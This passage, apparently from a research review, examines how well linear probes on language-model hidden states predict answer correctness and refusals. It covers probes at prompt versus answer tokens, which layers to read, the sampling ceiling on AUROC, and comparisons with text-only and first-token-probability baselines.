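Ashok and May also tested probes on earlier tokens in the prompt, using CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Probes on tokens in the first quarter of the question text were close to random. Accuracy rose steadily with later tokens, then jumped at the last ones. The early probes were slightly more confident than the later ones, though much less accurate, so using them for an earlier warning would be a mistake.

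Part of this jump may come from the prompt's layout. In Ashok and May's example prompt, the answer options come last, just before "Explanation:". If the CosmosQA prompts had the same layout, the model couldn't compare all the options until it reached the end. Listing the options first and the question last would help separate this effect from the model's processing at the final token.

Some information becomes readable earlier. Gottesman and Geva's probe, for example, needed only a name. In the arithmetic problems, a value stated in the prompt was readable as soon as it appeared. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness also tends to become readable before refusal does. The earliest useful position therefore depends on when the necessary information appears and how much processing the model must then do.

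### Which layers look furthest ahead

Pal and colleagues got their best results for the next token from GPT-J's last layer, but for later tokens the middle layers were best. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the final answer was easiest to read from layers between the middle and the end of the network, and they focused on layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a smaller model.

A transformer's structure gives a reason for this. Later tokens can use an earlier position's hidden state only through attention, and each layer's attention takes its input from the layer below. The last layer has no layer above it, so its output is used only to compute the scores for the next token. Information that matters only for tokens after the next one has no use there, though the model doesn't necessarily remove it.

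The best layer to read depends on what is being forecast. Dong and colleagues forecast reply length and step count best from the middle layers, and the animal in a story and the chosen option best from later ones. They could forecast correctness about equally well from every layer except the first few. Ashok and May found that early layers did poorly and that whether middle or late layers did best depended on the dataset. Someone who uses one layer for all forecasts, such as layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, may therefore conclude that a signal is missing when it is only easier to read from another layer.

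## Do probes on generated tokens predict better?

Probes on generated tokens usually predict better, but often not by much. When researchers probe the same model before and after it writes a short answer, the later probe's AUROC is mostly 0 to 0.1 higher. The largest gap in the main comparisons below is 0.14, and in a few cases the earlier probe does better. If the model samples its answer, part of the outcome depends on chance after the prompt ends, and no forecast from the prompt can predict that part. The model also does more computation as it writes, which can make the outcome easier to predict even when chance plays no role.

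### The ceiling for sampled answers

All sampled answers to a prompt start from the same hidden state at the last prompt token, even if some are correct and others wrong. At best, a probe can use that state to predict the probability of a correct answer, while the generated text shows whether a particular answer is correct.

This limits the AUROC of even a perfect forecaster. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its prompts and 30% of the time on the other half, and the forecaster knows each prompt's probability exactly. With 100 prompts of each kind and one sampled answer per prompt, we expect 90 correct and 10 wrong answers on the easy prompts, and 30 correct and 70 wrong ones on the hard prompts. AUROC compares each of the 120 correct answers with each of the 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs:

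- In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the correct answer comes from an easy prompt and the wrong one from a hard prompt, so the forecaster ranks them correctly.
- In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs, the correct answer comes from a hard prompt and the wrong one from an easy prompt, so the forecaster ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 3,000 pairs, both prompts have the same probability, and each tie counts as half.

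The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81. A probe on the finished answers could in principle reach 1.

For any mix of prompts, the ceiling is

½ + D / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the average probability of success and D is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of two randomly drawn prompts. In the example, m is 0.6 and D is 0.3. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling is 0.83. If every prompt has the same probability, D is 0 and the best possible AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC of 0.75 on sampled answers may therefore be close to the best that any pre-generation probe could do.

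The best achievable prediction accuracy rises as the model writes. If a model has a 0.6 chance of giving the right year of birth, the words "He was born in" probably change that chance little, but the year itself determines whether the answer is right. More text can't make a perfect forecaster worse, because it could ignore the new words, but a real probe can get worse because it depends on what the hidden state at one token contains.

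With greedy decoding, each prompt has only one output, so its probability of success is either 0 or 1 and the ceiling disappears. A gap between early and late probes on greedy answers therefore comes from the extra computation, or from information becoming easier for a simple probe to read.

### Where in the answer to look

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of the last prompt token and the last answer token in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They trained linear probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers per question to compute the labels and took the hidden states from a separate greedy answer. AUROC ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 across models and four question sets at the last answer token, and was slightly lower at the last prompt token.

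The small gap makes sense because semantic entropy describes the range of answers a model might give to a prompt, and one answer doesn't show how much the others differ from it. The sampling ceiling therefore doesn't apply, apart from the noise of estimating entropy from ten samples. For the same reason, we can't infer much from this result about forecasting whether a particular answer will be correct.

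On BioASQ, one of the four sets, a probe could also do well at either position by recognizing yes-or-no questions, without detecting any uncertainty. The set contains many of these questions, and their answers have low entropy because they have few possible meanings. Kossen and colleagues think this is why the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was very high even in the early layers.

They also tested two 70-billion-parameter models on one-sentence answers of about 100 characters, instead of about 15. Probes at both positions still worked well, but the best layer was more often in the middle of the network. They attribute this to the last layers' role in predicting the next token.

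The choice of which generated token to probe also matters, much more for long answers than for answers of one or two words. According to Miftakhova and Zaytsev's summary, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the truthfulness signal is concentrated at specific tokens. The important ones are the exact answer tokens, which state the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". A comparison that uses only the last token of a long answer may therefore underestimate how well probes on generated tokens can predict.

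### Question answering with a passage

Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared probes applied before generation with probes applied after it, using five models and questions that came with a passage of text. Their probe that learns how to weight tokens uses the prompt's tokens before generation and only the answer's tokens afterward. The figures below are for probes trained on soft labels and are in hundredths of AUROC.

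On SQuAD, the later probe was ahead by 0.5 to 10.8 points, depending on the model. The smallest gap, for Gemma-4-E2B, grows to 1.8 when comparing the best probe at each stage, because that model's best later probe used yes-or-no labels. On HotpotQA, the gap averaged 6.5 points and reached 13.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. On Natural Questions, it averaged only 0.4, and for Qwen3.5-9B the earlier probe was ahead by 4.2.

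An earlier probe can predict better here because the later one gives no weight to the prompt's tokens. The answer's hidden states can draw on the prompt through attention, but they may not keep everything a probe could use. A probe that reads both the prompt and the answer would better test how much the answer adds.

None of these results comes from a probe on the last prompt token alone. Even the study's linear baseline averages the final layer's states over the entire prompt, including tokens that come before the question. This average seems to be a poor summary of the prompt, and using it makes generated tokens look more useful than they are. With yes-or-no labels, the average gap on SQuAD was 8.6 points for the averaging probe and 6.0 for the one with learned weights. Soft labels reduced it further to 4.3, about half the original gap.

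Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the gap widens as answers get longer and require more reasoning. The results on HotpotQA's multi-fact questions fit the claim about reasoning, but the paper's additional tests don't support the claim about length. On RAGTruth, which has long replies based on retrieved documents, the probe with learned weights scored about the same before and after generation for two models. For the third, Llama 2 13B, it scored higher before generation (0.673) than after (0.604). All the RAGTruth scores are low, so there may have been little signal to compare. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the scores before and after generation differed by no more than about 0.01 for three models, but by 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

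The HotpotQA figures also need checking. The scores for soft and yes-or-no labels are identical for two models before generation and for three of the five afterward, so some numbers may be copying errors.

### The last prompt token against the last answer token

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compares prompt and answer tokens more directly in a study of Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage, using greedy decoding. The study then ran each prompt and answer through the model again and saved the hidden states at the last prompt token and the last answer token. Logistic regression at each position predicted whether the answer matched the reference.

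| Language | Model | Last prompt token | Last answer token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.042 |
| English | Mistral 7B | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.139 |
| English | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.066 |
| Hindi | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.017 |
| Hindi | Mistral 7B | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0.043 |
| Hindi | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Hinglish | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.017 |
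| Hinglish | Mistral 7B | 0.893 | 0.977 | 0.084 |
| Hinglish | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.019 |

The later position was better in all nine comparisons. Decoding was greedy, so chance can't account for the difference. Each score comes from the best layer for that position, which probably inflates both columns a little.

The English results are the most reliable. The models answered 61 to 86% of the English questions correctly, but Mistral got only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions right, and an AUROC based on so few correct answers is imprecise. The low Hindi score may also partly reflect grading errors. The grader compared the words of each answer with those of the reference, so a correct answer written in English would have shared no words with a Hindi reference.

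The grading method may also explain part of Mistral's large gap in English. The grader counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score (F1) was at least 0.5. If the reference is one word and the model gives a four-word answer containing it, the score is 0.4, so the grader marks a correct answer as wrong. The hidden state at the end of an answer could easily reflect how wordy the answer was, while the state at the end of the prompt can only help predict that wordiness. Regrading the answers by meaning would show how much of the 0.139 gap remains.

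### Improving the earlier probe

The probing method can matter as much as the position. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few extra vectors into the model's input and train them together with a linear probe, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The vectors work like additional prompt tokens, except that training can give them any values. They most often worked best at the beginning of the input, where every later token can attend to them.

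The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on trivia, grade-school math and medical exam questions. Their method, applied before generation, beat an ordinary linear probe applied to the finished answer in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

The comparison changes both the method and the position, so it doesn't show that the prompt contains more information than the answer. On finished answers, the extra vectors raised AUROC on trivia from 0.755 to 0.868 for the 32-billion-parameter model, a gain of 0.113, which is larger than most of the gaps between early and late probes described above. The layer and the number of vectors were also chosen using tests on finished answers, so the pre-generation version might improve further if both were tuned for it.

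The extra vectors change how the model processes the prompt, so a good score doesn't show that the same information was available in the ordinary hidden state. The P(IK) classifier of Kadavath and colleagues has the same limitation, because its training changed the whole model. The extra-vector method also takes more compute. Training took about 85 minutes on a GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia. Because the vectors would also influence the reply, anyone who wants the model's normal answer would presumably have to process the prompt twice.

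### When the score falls after the first few tokens

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report the opposite pattern for some models. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and decoded greedily. They then trained linear probes at the last prompt token (position 0) and at each of the first four generated tokens. AUROC fell between positions 0 and 4 for Pythia-1.4B (from 0.663 to 0.580), GPT-2 XL (from 0.658 to 0.592) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.630 to 0.601). It stayed the same for Pythia-6.9B and rose slightly for the three smallest models.

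The statistical evidence for a decline is weak. Roy and colleagues write that the result for Pythia-1.4B survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for running several tests. But with seven tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and theirs is 0.012. The study also lists each model's best probe score across all five positions, which is 0.726 for Pythia-1.4B. If the signal peaked at position 0, the best score should be 0.663. Perhaps one of the positions in between scored higher, or the two analyses used different layers.

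Even a real decline over four tokens wouldn't show that finished answers are harder to judge, because the fourth generated token might be in the middle of a name for one question and well past the answer for another. A single probe for position 4 has to work for all of these cases, whereas the last prompt token always has the same role. Probing the exact answer tokens, or the end of the answer, would be a fairer test of how much generation helps prediction.

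The study's own results suggest that finished answers contain a stronger signal. Roy and colleagues also scored each answer by the probability the model gave its tokens, adjusted for length. For every model with at least 410 million parameters, this score predicted correctness better than the best probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score's AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe.

Roy and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction could correct wrong answers. They computed the difference between the two classes' means and added it to the hidden state at position 0, in one layer, at six strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They conclude that the direction might only correlate with errors, or that steering at a single position is too crude.

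A third possibility is that something went wrong in the experiment. The rate stayed at exactly zero even when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling alone should turn some wrong answers into right ones, even if the added vector does nothing useful. A control that adds a random vector, or no vector, would show whether the setup could detect a correction. It is also unclear why a general direction for correctness should supply a specific fact the model lacks, so a failure here would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

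### 48 tokens into the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a probe can read some of the generated tokens and still make its forecast before the answer appears. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that sends each token through the same stack of layers four times. The main task is a set of logic puzzles. In each one, the model has to work out from a short list of facts and rules whether a claim must be true, must be false or can't be settled. The model sampled four answers to each puzzle, so the sampling ceiling applies.

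Kirin's probe averages the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. The test excluded replies that had already stated an answer by then. This exclusion matters because many models state their conclusion before the official answer line. In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe's input covered everything up to that line. In one set, 56% of the gradable replies had already given the correct conclusion, so the probe was partly evaluating a stated answer instead of predicting one.

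On the first set of puzzles, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities of the same 48 tokens gave 0.515. This comparison doesn't measure how much the generated tokens add to what the prompt already predicts. A test on a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles comes closer to measuring this, because its baseline included the model's state at the last prompt token, along with the token probabilities and six facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof. Adding the probe's hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC from 0.709 to 0.758. The baseline is unusually strong because one of the six facts is which option is correct.

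The 95% interval for that gain of 0.049 runs from 0.008 to 0.089, but the result depends somewhat on how the puzzles are divided for cross-validation. In 31 alternative divisions, the gain ranged from 0.038 to 0.056, and the interval excluded zero in 22 of them. The gain was similar on the first set (0.056) and smaller on grade-school mathematics problems (0.034), but the 95% intervals for both gains include zero.

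Kirin's cleanest evidence comes from pairs of replies to the same puzzle, one right and one wrong. Both replies share the same state at the last prompt token, so a pre-generation probe must give them the same score and can do no better than 50% at picking the correct one. The 48-token probe gave the correct reply the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs from puzzles it hadn't trained on. The difference in scores must come from the generated tokens, not from the puzzle's difficulty.

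The probe may mostly be detecting how early a reply reaches its final answer. Over all 237 such pairs, the wrong reply usually reached its final answer first. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong reply got there first, but only 52% when the correct reply did. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result. A separate language model, fine-tuned to predict correctness from the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens, ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, so much of what the generated tokens added was visible in the text.

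It is also unclear how widely the result holds. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics, and 57% of the logic pairs on a closely related Ouro model. Both intervals include 50%. The model tested on mathematics answered about 95% of the problems correctly, which left few pairs to test.

### How large the gaps are

The table compares early and late AUROC for each task. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the scores are averages over Miftakhova and Zaytsev's five models, with early probes reading all prompt tokens and late probes reading all answer tokens. For Singh's English passage questions, the probes read the last prompt token and the last answer token. For TriviaQA, the late probe reads only the fourth generated token. For the logic puzzles, the early score includes the extra facts and token probabilities in Kirin's baseline, so it is probably higher than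 the prompt state alone would give.

| Task | Model | Early | Late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Average of five | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.043 |
| Natural Questions | Average of five | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.004 |
| HotpotQA | Average of five | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.065 |
| English passage questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.042 |
| English passage questions | Mistral 7B | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.139 |
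| English passage questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.066 |
| TriviaQA | Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | −0.083 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | −0.066 |
| TriviaQA | Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.001 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | −0.029 |
| Logic puzzles, 48 tokens in | Ouro-RLTT | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 |

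## Could the prompt text or the output probabilities predict as well?

A probe needs access to the model's hidden states. A text classifier needs only the prompt, and every prefill already produces the probabilities for the first answer token. If either predicts as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the hidden state contains anything special, and there is less reason to train a probe. Text classifiers often come close to the probe at predicting whether the model will answer correctly. The hidden state's advantage over text looks clearer for refusal, although for one model the first token of the reply may be enough to predict it.

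### Shortcuts in the question

Suppose a model is good at science and bad at history. A probe could score well above chance by recognizing the topic and predicting success on every science question and failure on every history question. Its predictions would not depend on whether the model had learned any particular fact.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes this problem and two others like it. Questions with two possible answers are easy to get right by guessing, so a probe can score better by recognizing their form. Some answer keys are also incomplete. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks "mathematics" as wrong. A probe can then learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

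To measure these effects, they used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. It is too small to store many facts and contains no information about Llama 3 8B, the model under study. They trained small neural networks of the same design to predict whether Llama's answers would be right, either from sBERT's vector for the question or from Llama's hidden state where the answer begins. They repeated the test on controlled versions of the data, which left out two-answer questions, kept the training and test topics separate, or did both. The table gives AUROC.

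| Dataset | Text | Hidden state | Gap | Text, controlled | Hidden state, controlled | Gap, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The hidden state's AUROC of 0.888 on ParaRel is less impressive given that a tiny model with no access to Llama gets 0.826. Still, the hidden state did better in all eight comparisons, and each comparison used the same classifier for both, unlike Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' TriviaQA test.

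Seo and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of the model's self-awareness and suggest that probes use more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. I'm wary of subtracting one AUROC score from another, because the scores aren't additive. When the text alone gives 0.83, the hidden state can add at most 0.17, so the gap may grow simply because the text score fell. Separating the topics can also lower a classifier's score even if it wasn't relying on topic, because it may transfer badly to new topics.

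*FactCheckmate* (2024), an earlier paper on predicting hallucinations, tested whether its predictor was classifying the questions instead of the hidden states. The control's accuracy was close to 50%, and the paper concluded that question difficulty did not explain its results. The sBERT scores are a reason not to assume this holds for other datasets.

### The model's own embeddings as a baseline

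A text baseline doesn't need a second model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments that earlier work had taken as evidence of introspection, because a model succeeded at predicting labels that researchers had computed from its own hidden states. For labels based on the main direction of variation in those states, a linear probe did at least as well as the model. The probe used only the average of the input's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

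They also tested labels from a probe for whether a described action was unethical. When they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, its direction no longer followed the meaning of the text, and the model predicted this probe's labels only about as accurately as always guessing the more common one.

The embedding baseline would also suit pre-generation probes, but only if it averages over the whole prompt. The last prompt token often has the same embedding in every prompt, and a probe can't distinguish prompts by an embedding they all share. So when a probe's performance starts at chance at the embedding and rises through the layers, that doesn't show that the outcome was unpredictable from the text.

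### Removing prompt length from the hidden states

A researcher can also remove a suspected shortcut from the hidden states and measure how much predictive accuracy remains. Di Cicco (2026) did this for prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that grades code with unit tests, and passed 178 of them on its first attempt. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token, with the layer chosen using only the training data.

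To remove length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the state's 2,560 components, using only the training tasks, and subtracted its prediction:

adjusted component = component − (a + b × number of prompt tokens)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.002, the predicted value for a 600-token prompt is 1.3, so an actual value of 1.5 becomes 0.2. Retraining the probe on the adjusted states gave the second score below. All three scores are averages over 50 random splits.

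| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

This is good evidence that the probe isn't just measuring length. A curved relationship with length, which subtracting a line would leave in place, can't explain the result, because a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network scored between 0.642 and 0.657 with length as their only input. The paper's intervals of about ±0.01 cover only different splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for AUROC gives about ±0.035 for a new set of 444 tasks, which is still far too small to explain the gap.

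Length is a weak baseline, though, and the study has no stronger one. Its tasks are divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, but the analysis does not control for tier. Suppose the tiers were equally large and the model passed 80%, 30% and 10% of them, invented rates that average to its actual pass rate of 40%. Predicting from the tier alone would then give an AUROC of 0.82, close to the length-adjusted probe's 0.842. The probe could therefore be detecting only how hard a task is for any model.

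Topic and solution length are also uncontrolled. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so some attempts may have failed because the program didn't fit. A word-count classifier on the task descriptions and a separate AUROC for each tier would have been easy to add.

### Removing too much

Removing too many features can also remove what the probe is meant to detect. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide an unintended example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deductive reasoning (applying rules), inductive reasoning (generalizing from patterns) and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation). A probe on Qwen3-14B's state at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they removed the linear effects of the source dataset, the number of answer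 options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Because each type came from a single dataset, removing the dataset's effects also removed the average differences between the types.

They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but their experiment can't show this. Each dataset supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so the source and the label were the same variable. Removing the source's effect moves the averages of the three classes to the same point, which leaves a linear probe almost no way to tell them apart. That would happen even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. The experiment does show that this design can't distinguish format from reasoning, which is a fair criticism of other studies that use it.

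One of the supporting figures also looks wrong. The paper reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that uses only the number of answer options. Only one of the three datasets has two options, so the classifier could always identify that dataset and guess between the other two, which would give about 67% accuracy.

The same problem arises when predicting correctness. If longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, removing the effect of length also removes some of what the model computed about difficulty. Part of the drop from 0.881 to 0.842 in Di Cicco's study may therefore come from losing that information.

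### ConfabQA

If we compare only questions that share the suspected confound, we don't have to subtract anything. Kazei designed ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, for such comparisons, with date as the confound. Many tests of what a model knows combine well-known older facts with events after its training data ends (the cutoff). The model gets the older facts right and the later events wrong, so a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

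ConfabQA therefore adds a third category. It has 143 questions about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, and 488 about later events. A typical obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Rod Steiger's win was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. The model answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events.

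The probe competes with four logistic regressions that have no access to the hidden state:

- one on the question's words and word pairs, with rarer ones weighted more heavily
- one on eight surface features, such as length, capitalized words and the year mentioned
- one that adds the subject area to those features
- one that also adds the category (well-known, obscure or after the cutoff)

The table compares the probe's best layer with the best of the four.

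| Model | Forecast | Best baseline | Hidden state | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct or not, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct or not, before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct or not, obscure only | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Correct or not, all questions | 88.0% | 89.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correct or not, all questions | 91.8% | 94.3% | +2.4 |
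| Qwen3-1.7B | Refused or wrong | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refused or wrong, after the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refused or wrong | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refused or wrong | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |

For correctness on Qwen, the hidden state adds at most 3 points, while scores varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, because it takes the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines. In a simplified version of the test with shuffled labels, which removed any real signal, the probe still scored 0.6 points higher on average.

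However, this baseline is hard to beat. Its best version for predicting correctness includes the category, which is a person's judgment of how hard the question should be and isn't in the text. Without the category, the best baseline reaches 77.9%, which leaves a small advantage of 4.5 points over the text.

The refusal results are more convincing. Among questions about events after the cutoff, the date is much less useful for predicting refusals, and the margin on Qwen was larger there than overall. Llama's 2.2-point margin was within the variation between folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 later questions it didn't answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to distinguish from refusals.

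The probe's larger advantage for refusal may depend on who grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies in these tests. Kazei also had a Gemini model with web search regrade all 784 replies, and the two graders agreed on 87%. With Gemini's labels, the probe's margin over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusal and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 for correctness, so correctness had the larger margin. This weakens the main table's evidence that Qwen's hidden state is informative about refusal and nearly useless for correctness.

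### Llama's large margins on trivia

The results for correctness were different on two outside datasets. Kazei ran the same comparison on samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose questions concern people and things of varying popularity, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Llama 3.2 3B's hidden state beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points. The margin on PopQA was still only 5.8 points for a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't seem to explain the difference between Llama and Qwen.

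Llama refuses far more often than Qwen, and these labels count refusals as incorrect. Leaving the refusals out lowered Llama's margins only a little:

| Dataset | Model | Questions | Best baseline | Hidden state | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 710 | 75.9% | 79.2% | 3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 204 | 61.6% | 82.4% | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 800 | 60.0% | 69.4% | 9.4 |
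| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 358 | 56.5% | 74.2% | 17.7 |

Kazei suggests that Llama's extra margin comes from a training stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, which is plausible but untested. The margin may also be larger because Llama's text baseline had less training data. On PopQA, the two probes are only 3 points apart, while the text baselines are 14 points apart. Most of Llama's extra margin there therefore comes from its worse baseline, which was trained on less than a third as many questions as the other.

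A word-based classifier is poorly suited to trivia questions. Most names will appear only once in a few hundred questions, so it can't learn which ones are famous. A pretrained text encoder can, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one in a text predictor that beat the hidden-state direction on TriviaQA for two Llama models. Llama 3.2 3B's margin of 21 to 25 points would probably shrink against such a predictor, but it might not disappear, since on TriviaQA a little over half of Llama's lead over Qwen came from a better probe.

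### Refusals predicted from text alone

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) predicted ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt text alone because they had no access to its hidden states. They trained classifiers on 10,000 Quora questions, many of them meant to provoke, using labels from a separate classifier that had marked each of ChatGPT's replies as a refusal or not. On 985 hand-labeled questions, the older language model BERT predicted refusal with 75.9% accuracy, logistic regression on words and short phrases with 73.9%, and a random forest with 72.2%.

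Always predicting compliance would have been right about 69% of the time, since ChatGPT complied with 93% of roughly 400 sincere questions and 53% of roughly 600 insincere ones. BERT's accuracy was some 7 points higher. The strongest predictors of refusal were words such as "trump", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" predicted compliance.

Text baselines did far better in Wang and colleagues' tests, but those tests drew harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, while these questions all came from one website. The strength of a text baseline depends heavily on how the prompts were assembled, so a probe's margin on one dataset may not hold on another. Kazei's probes for predicting Llama's refusals on ordinary trivia questions with no offensive wording beat the text baselines by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA.

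### First-token probabilities and stated confidence

Prefill produces a probability for every possible first token, so the model's confidence in that token can also be used as a predictor, with almost no extra computation. Seo and colleagues predicted correctness from the average of the highest few probabilities. This average did worse than the hidden-state probe on every original dataset, with an AUROC of 0.649 on Mintaka, for example, compared with the probe's 0.771, and it performed at chance on Explain.

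One likely reason is that many answers begin with a word like "The", whose probability has little to do with the fact in question. Seo and colleagues therefore told the model to answer in one word, so that the first token would be part of the answer itself. On the controlled datasets, this single number then did slightly better than the probe in three cases out of four:

| Controlled dataset | First-token confidence | Same, one-word answer | Hidden state |
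|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 |
| ParaRel | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
| Explain | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Combining the 8-billion-parameter model's probe with one-word confidence predicted better than either alone on every dataset except Mintaka, so the two carry slightly different information. But the instruction changes the prompt, so a normal answer would need a second pass.

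Confidence over the whole answer is available only after generation, and the evidence that it predicts correctness is mixed. In Roy and colleagues' study, it predicted correctness better than the probe for all but the smallest models. For Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, Kazei found that the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for other responses, with heavy overlap. When the model named the wrong director for *Three Colors: Blue*, its tokens had an average probability of about 0.96. Refusals are also fluent, high-probability text. The entropy of the next-token probabilities closely tracked the average probability, so it added little.

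Asking the model to state its confidence in words seems to be the weakest option, because stated confidence predicted poorly in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia test.

### Why a last-layer probe resembles the first token's probabilities

The model computes a score for each token by multiplying its final-layer state h, after normalization, by a vector u that belongs to that token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For two possible first tokens, "As" and "The", this gives

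log(p(As) / p(The)) = (u(As) − u(The)) · h

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the components of h, which is what a linear probe computes. Conversely, every linear probe on this state should, in practice, be a weighted sum of first-token scores. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 token vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so some combination of them should equal any weights a probe might learn.

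All the information available to a last-layer probe is therefore also in the full set of scores. The probe can still predict better than the top probability or the entropy, because each of those reduces about 152,000 scores to one number that wasn't chosen for the task. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the state may contain information that never affects the first token.

Kazei's refusal probe on Qwen worked best at the last layer, and the ten tokens that its direction favored most were all versions of the word "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so a much simpler method would predict a refusal whenever the most probable first token is on a short list of tokens that usually begin refusals.

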